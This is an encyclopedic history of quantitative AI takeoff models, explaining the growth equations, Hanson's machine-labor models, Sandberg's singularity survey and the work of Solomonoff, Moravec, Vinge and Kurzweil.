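# The history of quantitative AI takeoff models, from intelligence explosion microeconomics to GATE

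## What a takeoff model is and the growth equations behind it

A takeoff model is a set of equations for how fast artificial intelligence, and often the world economy, would grow once machines can do the work that people do now, including the work of improving machines. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a limited economic effect to doing nearly all cognitive work, or to surpassing humans. Modelers choose different start and end points for that period, so a "five-year takeoff" may cover different events in different models. Computer scientists, economists and forecasters have published such models from the 1980s to 2026. Most of the mathematics comes from a few equations in the economics of growth.

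### From Good's argument to a model

The modelers set out to quantify an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, usually cited to his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass humans at designing machines. It could then design a still better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

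Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, after which science would develop explosively. A footnote defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

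To turn these claims into a model, a modeler has to add a measure of progress, a rule for how progress affects further progress, and numbers to put into the rule. "Far faster than ever before" is a comparison without a scale, and the 1978 date isn't based on a rule of growth.

Choosing a measure is hard because nobody has a good unit of intelligence. Some modelers use gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Others use the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay on these feedback loops, points out that a model based on efficiency describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labor and leaves out any gain from AI systems becoming smarter.

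### Growth that feeds on itself

Let A stand for whatever the modeler measures. The standard rule is

dA/dt = k·A^m

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, and k sets the general pace. The feedback exponent m sets how strongly the current level of A affects its growth. Some papers call this exponent r, but r has another meaning below. Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.1 and time is measured in years. A then starts growing at 10% a year for any value of m, and the curves for different values of m are hard to tell apart for the first few years.

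| Year | A if m = 0.5 | A if m = 1 | A if m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When m is 0.5, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from 10% a year to 5% by year 20. When m is exactly 1, the rate stays at 10%, which is ordinary exponential growth. Any m above 1 produces superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. In the last column, it reaches 20% by year 10 and 200% by year 19.

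A quantity can reach infinity by a particular date. In the last column, A takes ten years to quadruple, then five years to quadruple again, then two and a half. The quadruplings never end, but 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to only 20, so they all happen before year 20. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. Aghion, Jones and Jones solve for it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In the notation used here, the date is 1/[(m − 1)·k·A₀^(m−1)], where A₀ is the starting level. It depends heavily on the size of m, as well as on whether m is above 1. With the same A₀ and k, the singularity is 20 years away if m is 1.5, 100 years away if m is 1.1, and 1,000 years away if m is 1.01.

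A singularity in this sense is a property of the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; modelers generally expect the equation to stop fitting before the date of the singularity. Exponential equations also stop fitting eventually, though the problem is milder. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) gives the example of bacteria that double every twenty minutes and would, if unchecked, match the mass of the earth in two days. Nobody expects that to happen, but an exponential is still the right curve for the first few hours.

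The usefulness of a singular model depends on how much A grows before levelling off. If A grows a millionfold, the model correctly describes an enormous change even though A never becomes infinite, but if A only doubles, the predicted singularity is of no interest. The equation includes no ceiling on A, so it can't be used to determine where A levels off. Jones analyzes one case with a ceiling, in which there is a best possible idea. An economy on a singular path reaches that idea in finite time and then grows only by accumulating more machines.

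The word "singularity" is also used for a weaker claim. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite by some date. Under the rule dA/dt = k·A^m, any m above 1 produces a Type II explosion. Critics of this power law prefer other rules, under which growth can accelerate forever without output becoming infinite by any date.

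### Production functions and the supply of ideas

So far, the growth of A has depended directly on A. In practice, people and equipment do the work, and economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the output produced by a given set of inputs. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) starts from Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labor. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling only the machines less than doubles it. As long as machines need workers, adding more machines for a fixed workforce eventually stops raising income, so lasting growth has to come from better technology.

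The older growth models treated technology as exogenous, meaning that the modeler set its growth rate, say at 2% a year, without explaining it. An endogenous quantity is one that the model itself determines. The distinction matters for takeoff models because a feedback loop can run only through endogenous quantities. In a model where AI progress follows a fixed schedule, AI cannot speed up that progress, however capable it becomes.

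The equation that most later modelers use to make technology endogenous goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. It is the ideas production function:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is now the stock of technology, L is research labor and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas in a year. If it is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many researchers.

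The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas get to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δ·L^λ/A^β. With β at 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research labor rises to make up for it. Steady growth therefore takes an ever larger research effort, and in the long run technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. If λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers rises by 3% a year, technology improves by 1% a year. Growth fades towards zero if the number of researchers stops rising. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside.

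Jones proposed the equation because earlier models, which in effect set β to zero, implied that more researchers should mean faster growth, and this did not match the record of the industrialized economies. Later estimates put β above zero but vary widely. Jones's 2021 paper gives a β of about 3 for the US economy as a whole, assuming that λ is 1. For Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, β is about 0.2, and even there a doubling in density came to require 18 times the research effort it took in the early 1970s. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites pooled estimates that suggest fairly strong duplication of effort (a λ well below 1) and only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas (a β much smaller than 3). The estimates differ partly because researchers can measure the input in dollars or staff and the output in patents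 or productivity.

### When AI supplies the research labor

In Jones's equation, people do the research, and better technology does not increase their number, at least not quickly. It might, however, increase the number of AI systems that do research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

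To put this into the equation, let A be the efficiency of AI software and let C be the amount of computing hardware that runs AI researchers. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many of them on the same chips, so L = C·A. Putting C·A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Hold the hardware fixed, and everything in front of the last A is a constant. What remains is the rule dA/dt = k·A^m from before, with

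m = 1 + λ − β

This exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. Modelers call r the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. For example, doubling cumulative research input doubles efficiency twice if r is 2, but raises it by only about 41%, or half a doubling, if r is 0.5.

The dividing line is r = 1 because doubling times shrink above it and grow below it. Each time A doubles, the AI workforce also doubles and produces 2^λ times as much research per year, but the next doubling of A needs 2^β times as much research as the last one did. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, software efficiency is about a thousand times higher and the doubling time is a quarter of what it was. If the two values are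 swapped, r is 0.67 and progress continues, but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

The value of r does not determine the speed of the explosion, because r depends on the ratio of λ to β, while m depends on the difference between them. For example, λ = 0.3 with β = 0.2 gives the same r as λ = 0.9 with β = 0.6, but m is 1.1 for the first pair and 1.3 for the second. The values of β quoted above also cannot be assumed to hold for AI software. With λ at 1, they imply an r of about 0.33 for the US economy and about 5 for chips, which are on either side of the threshold of 1. Whether r for AI software is above or below 1 has to be measured directly.

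### Bottlenecks and the CES function

The derivation also assumed that research needs only labor. AI research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* names both as possible bottlenecks. How much a shortage of one input would slow research depends on how well the other inputs can substitute for it.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers shift the ratio in which they use the two by σ percent. Trammell and Korinek give left shoes and right shoes as the extreme case: σ is zero, because no change in price would make anyone buy them in a ratio other than one to one. A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") is a production function in which σ stays the same whatever the quantities. For two equally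 weighted tasks, done in amounts X₁ and X₂, it reads

Y = (½·X₁^ρ + ½·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and one unit of each task gives an output of 1. If machines then take over the first task while the second stays at one unit, ten units of the first raise output to 1.82 and a hundred raise it to 1.98. Even an unlimited amount only doubles output to 2, because the second task is a bottleneck. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of X₁ times X₂, and output has no ceiling. A hundred units of the first task then give an output of 10, and a million give 1,000.

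The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. In this example, it is 1.35 times the original output at 0.3 and 512 times at 0.9. σ also determines how much of research AI would have to take over before growth explodes. In a version that Jones works through with an elasticity of 1, growth becomes singular once the automated share of research tasks reaches β, so if β were two thirds, people could still do a third of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues find that with an elasticity below 1, machines must do every task, since otherwise scarce human labor limits growth. Jones also gives a reason to doubt the more explosive version. Computers, lasers and laboratory instruments have been automating parts of research for a century, and US growth has not risen, although it might have fallen without them.

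The evidence favors an elasticity below 1, at least for the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3, citing published estimates for capital and labor that run from about 0.3 to 0.7. They also note that chips now carry some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. A low elasticity predicts this pattern, in which computers' share of income shrinks as the quantity of computing grows. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links". For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

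Those estimates concern capital and labor across whole industries. An AI laboratory instead combines research labor with computing power for experiments, so its elasticity could be higher or lower than 0.3.

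## Robin Hanson's growth models of machine intelligence, 1998–2001

In 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist then working on health policy at the University of California, Berkeley, used standard growth theory to ask what machines able to replace workers would do to the economy. His first answer was skeptical. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that investors carry out the best projects first, so the pace of growth depends on the worst project that still attracts money. A technology that improves only a few industries does not change that project. Even free electricity would do little at first, because most of the price of electricity covers transporting it. Hanson thought that the slow build-up of all technologies might bring very fast growth in about a century and a half. He wrote that anyone who expected it sooner should explain in standard economic terms how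 one technology could improve almost every kind of investment.

By September of that year, Hanson had drafted such an explanation himself. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which later authors date to 2001, changes an ordinary growth model only by letting machines do people's jobs. Such machines would affect almost every investment, because every industry uses labor. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later version for engineers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson points out that wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, while farming, mining, energy and transport each account for a small percentage of the economy.

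### Machines as workers

The production function is

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

Y is world output, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other form of capital, including education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1%. (This β is unrelated to the β that measures how fast ideas get harder to find.) Hanson keeps growth from accelerating without limit by making the three exponents add up to less than 1, so that doubling all the inputs less than doubles output.

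Labor is the sum of human workers (H) and machines intelligent enough to replace them (U), so L = H + U. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, but machines in U compete with workers for jobs.

Computers cost P per unit, and P falls steadily. Anyone who buys a computer to rent it out has to recover the interest on the purchase price and the value lost as new computers get cheaper. With an interest rate of I and prices falling at rate d, the yearly rent has to be (I + d)·P.

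At first this rent is far above the human wage, so nobody builds machine workers and U is zero. In a competitive market the wage is then α·Y/H, a fixed fraction of output per person. Cheaper computers raise output and therefore wages. Eventually the rent on a machine worker falls to the human wage. Investors then build machine workers whenever the wage exceeds the rent, which keeps the wage equal to (I + d)·P. With a constant interest rate, wages now fall as fast as computer prices and can drop below what a human needs to live on.

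Takeoff in this model begins when machine workers become worth building, which doesn't require a breakthrough at that time, and it has no set end. Trammell and Korinek relay an interpretation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated takeoff with Hanson, in which the machines are simulations of human brains that were always feasible but at first too expensive. In a 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek also credit Hanson with observing that machines need not get cheaper. If someone can build a machine that does all human work, at whatever cost, rising wages will eventually make it profitable.

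### From 4.3% to 45% a year

To find the steady growth rate g, Hanson adds up the growth of the inputs, each weighted by its exponent. A constant interest rate implies that K grows as fast as output. Computers get cheaper at rate d, so M grows faster than output, at g + d. Human labor grows with the population, at g_H, and technology improves at g_A. Collecting the terms gives

g = (g_A + α̃·g_H + γ̃·d) / (1 − β − γ̃)

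Before machines replace labor, α̃ = α and γ̃ = γ. Afterwards, the workforce also grows at g + d, because investors can build as many workers as they want. Labor's exponent is added to the exponent on computers, so α̃ becomes 0 and γ̃ becomes α + γ.

Hanson uses α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with 1.5% yearly growth in population and 1% in technology. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 0.347, or 35% a year:

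- Before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0207 / 0.48 = 4.3% a year
- After: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.1036 / 0.23 = 45% a year

The doubling time of the world economy drops from 16 years to 18 months. The numerator of the fraction grows fivefold because falling computer prices now affect inputs with a combined exponent of 0.27 instead of 0.02. The denominator roughly halves because investment now produces workers as well as equipment, so more of the output is reinvested.

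The number of machine workers grows at g + d, or about 80% a year, and doubles roughly every ten months. Output per worker, counting both humans and machines, therefore falls. Hanson calls this growth in the number of machines an "intelligence population explosion". The machines become cheaper and more numerous, but not more intelligent as they do in Good's argument. People who live on wages lose nearly everything, while people who own a constant share of the capital get richer about as fast as the economy grows.

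Most of the jump comes from assuming that computer prices keep falling. If prices stopped falling, the same formula would give 2.9% growth before the change and 4.3% after it. If they halved every four years, growth after the change would be about 25%. Hanson's 45% therefore depends on the price trend of the 1990s continuing in an economy whose workforce consists mostly of computers.

Other modelers reach fast growth without falling prices. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of the arguments, finds fast growth in a model with no technological progress at all, as long as an AI system that replaces a worker is cheap enough, because the stock of AI workers then grows fast enough by itself. Hanson's model needs falling prices because it has diminishing returns. His exponents add up to 0.77, which leaves 0.23 for inputs in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek interpret the missing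 input as land, and cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income. Hanson also raises his exponents by a fifth, so that they add up to 0.92, and lowers technology growth to keep the starting growth rate the same. The new doubling time is then under six months.

### Jobs that machines take slowly or not at all

Some customers may pay extra to have a human serve them. If such jobs keep α̃ at 0.05 instead of letting it fall to zero, the economy still grows very fast, doubling every 27 months. But wages rise instead of falling, growing with output per person at about 30% a year.

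The 27-month figure depends on Hanson's production function, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity below 1, the remaining human jobs would slow growth much more.

In the basic model, computers can suddenly do every job equally well. Hanson also builds a version in which they take over jobs gradually. He ranks jobs by people's advantage over computers, from smallest to largest. Computers do the jobs below a cutoff and people do those above it, and the cutoff rises as computers get cheaper. The human wage equals the rent on a computer multiplied by the human advantage in the job at the cutoff. That advantage grows as the cutoff rises, so wages can rise while computers get cheaper. If the advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If it grows without limit over the last few jobs, wages may never fall.

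Hanson uses this version to estimate how long the transition would take. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way along the line as in the job one quarter of the way along. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, computers would go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75% in four years. This change requires output per person to rise ninefold relative to the rent on a computer. A factor of three is needed to overcome the larger human advantage, and another factor of three is needed because people crowd into a quarter of the jobs instead of three quarters. The estimate doesn't depend much on the 22% growth rate, which is far outside historical experience. At 2% a year, the same change would take about six years.

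A further version separates hardware from software and raw labor from education, and only hardware prices fall quickly. A moving border still divides jobs between humans and machines, and the conclusions about growth and wages stay the same.

### Why Hanson kept technology exogenous

In all of these versions, technology improves on a fixed schedule. Machine workers do no research, and the schedule stays the same even when the economy grows ten times faster. Hanson chose this assumption so that readers could not blame the dramatic results on a peculiar feature of the model, and he called the estimates conservative.

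One variation shows what he was avoiding. In a learning-by-doing model, technology improves with experience. Hanson makes general technology rise as a power φ of all the output produced so far, and makes computer prices fall as a power ψ of all the computers made so far. The growth rate becomes

g = α̃·g_H / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ))

With φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89, this formula reproduces the familiar 16-year doubling time. If machines take over a small part of human work, so that α̃ falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months. With exogenous technology, the same change lowers it only to 14 years. At an α̃ of 0.24, the formula's denominator is negative, so no steady growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating.

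The result is extremely sensitive because the denominator starts at only 0.088 and falls by 0.091 for each 0.01 that moves from people to computers. A real economy this close to runaway growth would probably have reached it already, since machines have been taking over tasks for a century without any visible acceleration. The example is better evidence that endogenous technology can completely change the answer than that automating 4% of human work would cause runaway growth.

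"Conservative" fairly describes the fixed technology schedule and the diminishing returns, but it fits other assumptions less well. Investors in the model can build any amount of capital instantly, and it never wears out. The model also leaves out new kinds of jobs for people, which could slow the fall in wages.

### Economic history as a sequence of exponential modes

Hanson argued that the world economy had sped up by larger factors before, in reply to readers who might reject a growth rate of 45% out of hand because it is so far from experience. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product covering two million years.

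Most of these estimates come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred early output from population. For most of history people lived near subsistence, so total output roughly followed the number of people. For dates before 10,000 B.C., Hanson substituted two newer population estimates, about ten thousand people in 2 million B.C. and about half a million in 750,000 B.C. The growth rate of the earliest period therefore depends on very few numbers.

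Hanson describes growth as a series of exponential modes, each much faster than the one before. He combines the modes with a CES function, in which one parameter per transition sets how sudden the change is. The fit has an average error of 1.7%. The table gives the results, with the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Doublings so far |
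|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million B.C. | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | A.D. 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, although the economy of the 1990s doubled only about every 15 years. Hanson's explanation is that the change from farming to industry is very gradual and was then only about half complete. He also fitted a simple hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises smoothly, and got an average error of 10% and a singularity in 2004. (David Roodman later defended a more flexible model of smoothly accelerating growth.)

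Each mode in the table grows between about 140 and 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next change is similar in size, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson illustrates this with a transition that first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy grows by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years, unless it runs into some limit.

The forecast uses only three ratios, and one of them compares the economy with the size of animal brains. It also changed from version to version. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 mailing-list post, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years. His abstract for another version of the modes paper gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

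Hanson tested the method by refitting the curves to data from before 1900. A plain sum of four exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth. It got the doubling time of the industrial mode almost exactly right but put the transition 40 years too late. Hanson concluded that the method is less reliable for dates than for growth rates.

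### The projection for 2025

In the machine intelligence paper, Hanson cited his work on growth modes to argue that fast growth was not absurd. His median prediction from that work was that the world economy would shift to doubling every one to two years around 2025, though he noted that the uncertainty was large. He also pointed out that cheap computers would match the hardware power of the human brain at about the same time.

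The shift did not happen. A doubling time of one to two years means annual growth of 41% to 100%. The International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) forecasts 3.4% for 2027. At those rates, the economy would take more than 20 years to double.

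One missed median is weak evidence against a forecast with such wide uncertainty, and the May 2000 version of the modes paper already gave other possible dates for the next transition, from 1963 to 2162, depending on which past mode the current one resembles. The slow growth of the 2020s is a bigger problem for the fitted curve. In the curve, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, so the growth rate that year is the average of their two rates, about 5.5% a year, and it keeps rising after that. Actual growth is well below this, so there is little sign of an industrial mode that doubles every 6.3 years.

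The machine intelligence model doesn't predict dates, so the miss doesn't test it. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, given software as capable and efficient as the human brain. Hanson's model describes what happens to growth once machines can fill most jobs more cheaply than people, and world growth figures show no such change yet.

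### Growth and wages if machines can substitute for people

Economists who have since studied Hanson's question mostly agree with him about growth. In the models that Trammell and Korinek survey, fully automating production greatly raises the growth rate under almost any standard assumptions.

Trammell and Korinek disagree that wages must fall. They work through a simplified version of Hanson's model in which wages fall towards zero if technology makes equipment and robots more productive at the same rate, but level off if it improves only the equipment. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people and no fixed input such as land limits the economy, wages rise quickly, because each machine added to a huge stock makes human work slightly more valuable.

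In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation, which displaces workers, and new capital and higher productivity, which raise the value of the work that remains. Wages collapse if automation stays ahead for long enough. Using numbers from the present economy, they find that wages rise at first and then fall to a low level. Trammell and Korinek object that present-day data can't determine where wages end up, because different parameter values fit today's economy equally well but give different wages once machines can do everything.

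## Models of the technological singularity as surveyed by Anders Sandberg in 2010

Hanson's papers were among about a dozen models of very fast technological growth in print by 2010. That year Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, compared them in a survey. The word they had in common was "singularity", and Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings for it:

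- accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster
- self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of more technology
- intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still, as in Good's argument
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a prediction horizon, beyond which present knowledge cannot forecast anything
- a phase transition to a new form of organization
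- a complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until there is a crisis
- an inflexion point: the middle of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people, if any, find plausible

Some of these meanings contradict each other. Accelerating change implies that growth rates will keep rising, while an inflexion point implies that they will soon fall. Superintelligence doesn't require acceleration. In the simplest model in the survey, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly and eventually passes it. Sandberg treats Hanson's model as an economic version of this takeover.

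The confusion led some critics to assume that every singularity involved a mathematical infinity, which only the last meaning requires, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. It could also lead people to use the wrong evidence. Historical data can show whether change has been accelerating, but Sandberg thought it could probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion.

### Solomonoff's growing research community

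The oldest model of AI in the survey is by Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he supposes that someone has built a machine with roughly human ability in science. Training the first machine is expensive, but its memory can be copied cheaply into the next one, so another artificial researcher costs only as much as its hardware.

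Let C be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community alone equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The model has two equations:

dC/dt = R·x

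d(ln x)/dt = A·C

In the first, spending adds researchers, and it adds more when computing is cheap. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. A is a constant here, not the stock of technology. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halves the price of computing every four years, which makes A (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large halves the price in two years.

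The two equations combine into one. The second can be written as dx/dt = A·C·x. Multiply both sides by R, and replace R·x on the right with dC/dt:

R·dx/dt = A·C·dC/dt

The right-hand side is the rate at which A·C²/2 grows, so R·x and A·C²/2 always rise by the same amount. Since C and x both start at 1, R·x = R + A(C² − 1)/2. But R·x is also the growth of C, so

dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

For large C, this is the rule dA/dt = k·A^m with m = 2, and C becomes infinite at a finite time for any positive R. Integrating the equation gives a time of about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11.0 years if R is 0.1, and 21.4 years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the time less than five times as long. Solomonoff printed slightly longer times of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, which Sandberg repeats.

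Solomonoff also estimated dates for the takeoff. Hardware equal to a human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Takeoff in this model would start in 2025, and spending $10 million a year (an R of 0.1) would lead to the infinity in about 2036. These dates depended on somebody first finding a general theory of problem solving, which Solomonoff thought might take 1 to 50 years.

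Solomonoff did not expect a real infinity, and settled for a community that grows at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. With R at 0.1, the community takes 9.8 years to grow tenfold and only about one more year to reach a hundredfold. During that year, computing has to become a hundred times cheaper, and by the end its price is halving every two weeks, a pace factories would have trouble matching. Solomonoff called the continued fall in computing costs the critical part of the equations, and admitted that beyond the technologies already in sight, he was relying on faith in past performance.

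The model also assumes that ideas never get harder to find. In Jones's ideas production function, this model has λ = 1 and β = 0. For general values of λ and β, C eventually grows at a rate proportional to C raised to the power (1 + λ)/(1 + β). This exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, the same condition as in the later models of software research. If β is 0.2, Jones's figure for computer chips, the singularity still occurs, but the 11 years become about 15. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec with modeling AI labor as growing with the technology it improves, long before economists did.

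### Vinge, Moravec and the logarithmic factor

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay that has no equations. Vinge argued that people solve problems much faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and that machines running such simulations far faster would bring a change of similar size. Sandberg suggests formalizing this as exponential growth in which each new technology shortens the doubling time. Whether the result is a finite-time singularity depends on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a singularity before 2005 or after 2030 would be surprising, and *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2010) gives the same range.

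Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, relates world knowledge W to computer power V, scaling both so that the constants disappear. Each unit of added knowledge multiplies computer power by a constant factor, so V = exp(W). If a fixed number of people do all the research, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V, and V becomes infinite in finite time.

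In the case Moravec considered most realistic, people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V. For a long time, growth looks like ordinary Moore's law. When computers contribute exactly as much as people, the singularity is one ordinary doubling time away, or two years if computer power had been doubling every two years.

Moravec thought that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". Innovations multiply each other's effects only if they are independent, and a new idea often makes an old one obsolete. Searching a growing body of knowledge also takes more and more computation. Moravec therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computer power. The model still produced a singularity even when V was only the square of W, but not when V was equal to W.

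The programmer Hal Finney questioned the other half of the loop in a message quoted in Hanson's *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999). He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. If V = W², this objection could rule out a singularity. For example, if the rate of knowledge growth is proportional only to the square root of computing power, dW/dt is proportional to W, and growth is merely exponential. If V = exp(W), the same change only postpones the singularity.

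Moravec (2003) then looked for the exact border between growth that leads to a singularity and growth that does not. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* starts from the power law, with x equal to 1 at time zero, in which every exponent above 1 leads to a singularity.

Some growth rules rise faster than x but more slowly than any power of x above 1. Moravec multiplied x by (1 + log x), using natural logarithms. The result is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Growth is extremely fast, but x stays finite at every date. Raising the logarithmic factor to any power above 1, such as by squaring it, produces a singularity again.

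To see why, let u = 1 + log x. The percentage growth rate of x is then du/dt, so the rule dx/dt = x·(1 + log x)^p becomes du/dt = u^p. The logarithm of x therefore follows the same power law that x followed before. If p is 1, the logarithm grows exponentially and never becomes infinite, but if p is above 1, both the logarithm and x become infinite in finite time.

| Rule for dx/dt | x at time 1 | x at time 1.5 | x at time 2 | x at time 3 |
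|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 20 |
| x^1.5 | 4 | 16 | infinite | |
| x·(1 + log x) | 5.6 | 33 | 595 | 190 million |
| x·(1 + log x)^1.5 | 20 | 3.3 million | infinite | |

The third rule has no singularity, yet it stays ahead of the second until time 1.87, shortly before the second becomes infinite. Early data from such curves would do little to show which kind of growth was under way. The distinction may also matter little in practice, since a real process could hit a physical limit long before x reached 190 million.

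### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil defended a double exponential as the actual course of technology. The derivation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, begins with computer power proportional to knowledge (V = c₁·W) and knowledge growing in proportion to computer power (dW/dt = c₂·V). Together they give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds the resources that society spends on computation, N, which grow exponentially as N = c₃·exp(c₄·t). The growth of knowledge becomes

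dW/dt = c₁·c₂·N·W

The percentage growth rate of W is now proportional to N. It therefore rises exponentially, and W follows a double exponential.

Sandberg objected that N, the spending on computers, grows on a fixed schedule regardless of knowledge, W. More knowledge should make the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computers. The model has no finite-time singularity because N is independent of W. If N depended on W even slightly, for instance as W^0.1, dW/dt would be proportional to W^1.1 and the model would have one. Kurzweil's own argument supports the objection, because the same appendix attributes the economy's exponential growth to the growing power of technology.

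Kurzweil also derived the same curve by supposing that the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, which adds a term W·log W to the growth of knowledge. This is Moravec's rule x·(1 + log x). Kurzweil preferred it to a power of W above 1 because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the trends matched a double exponential.

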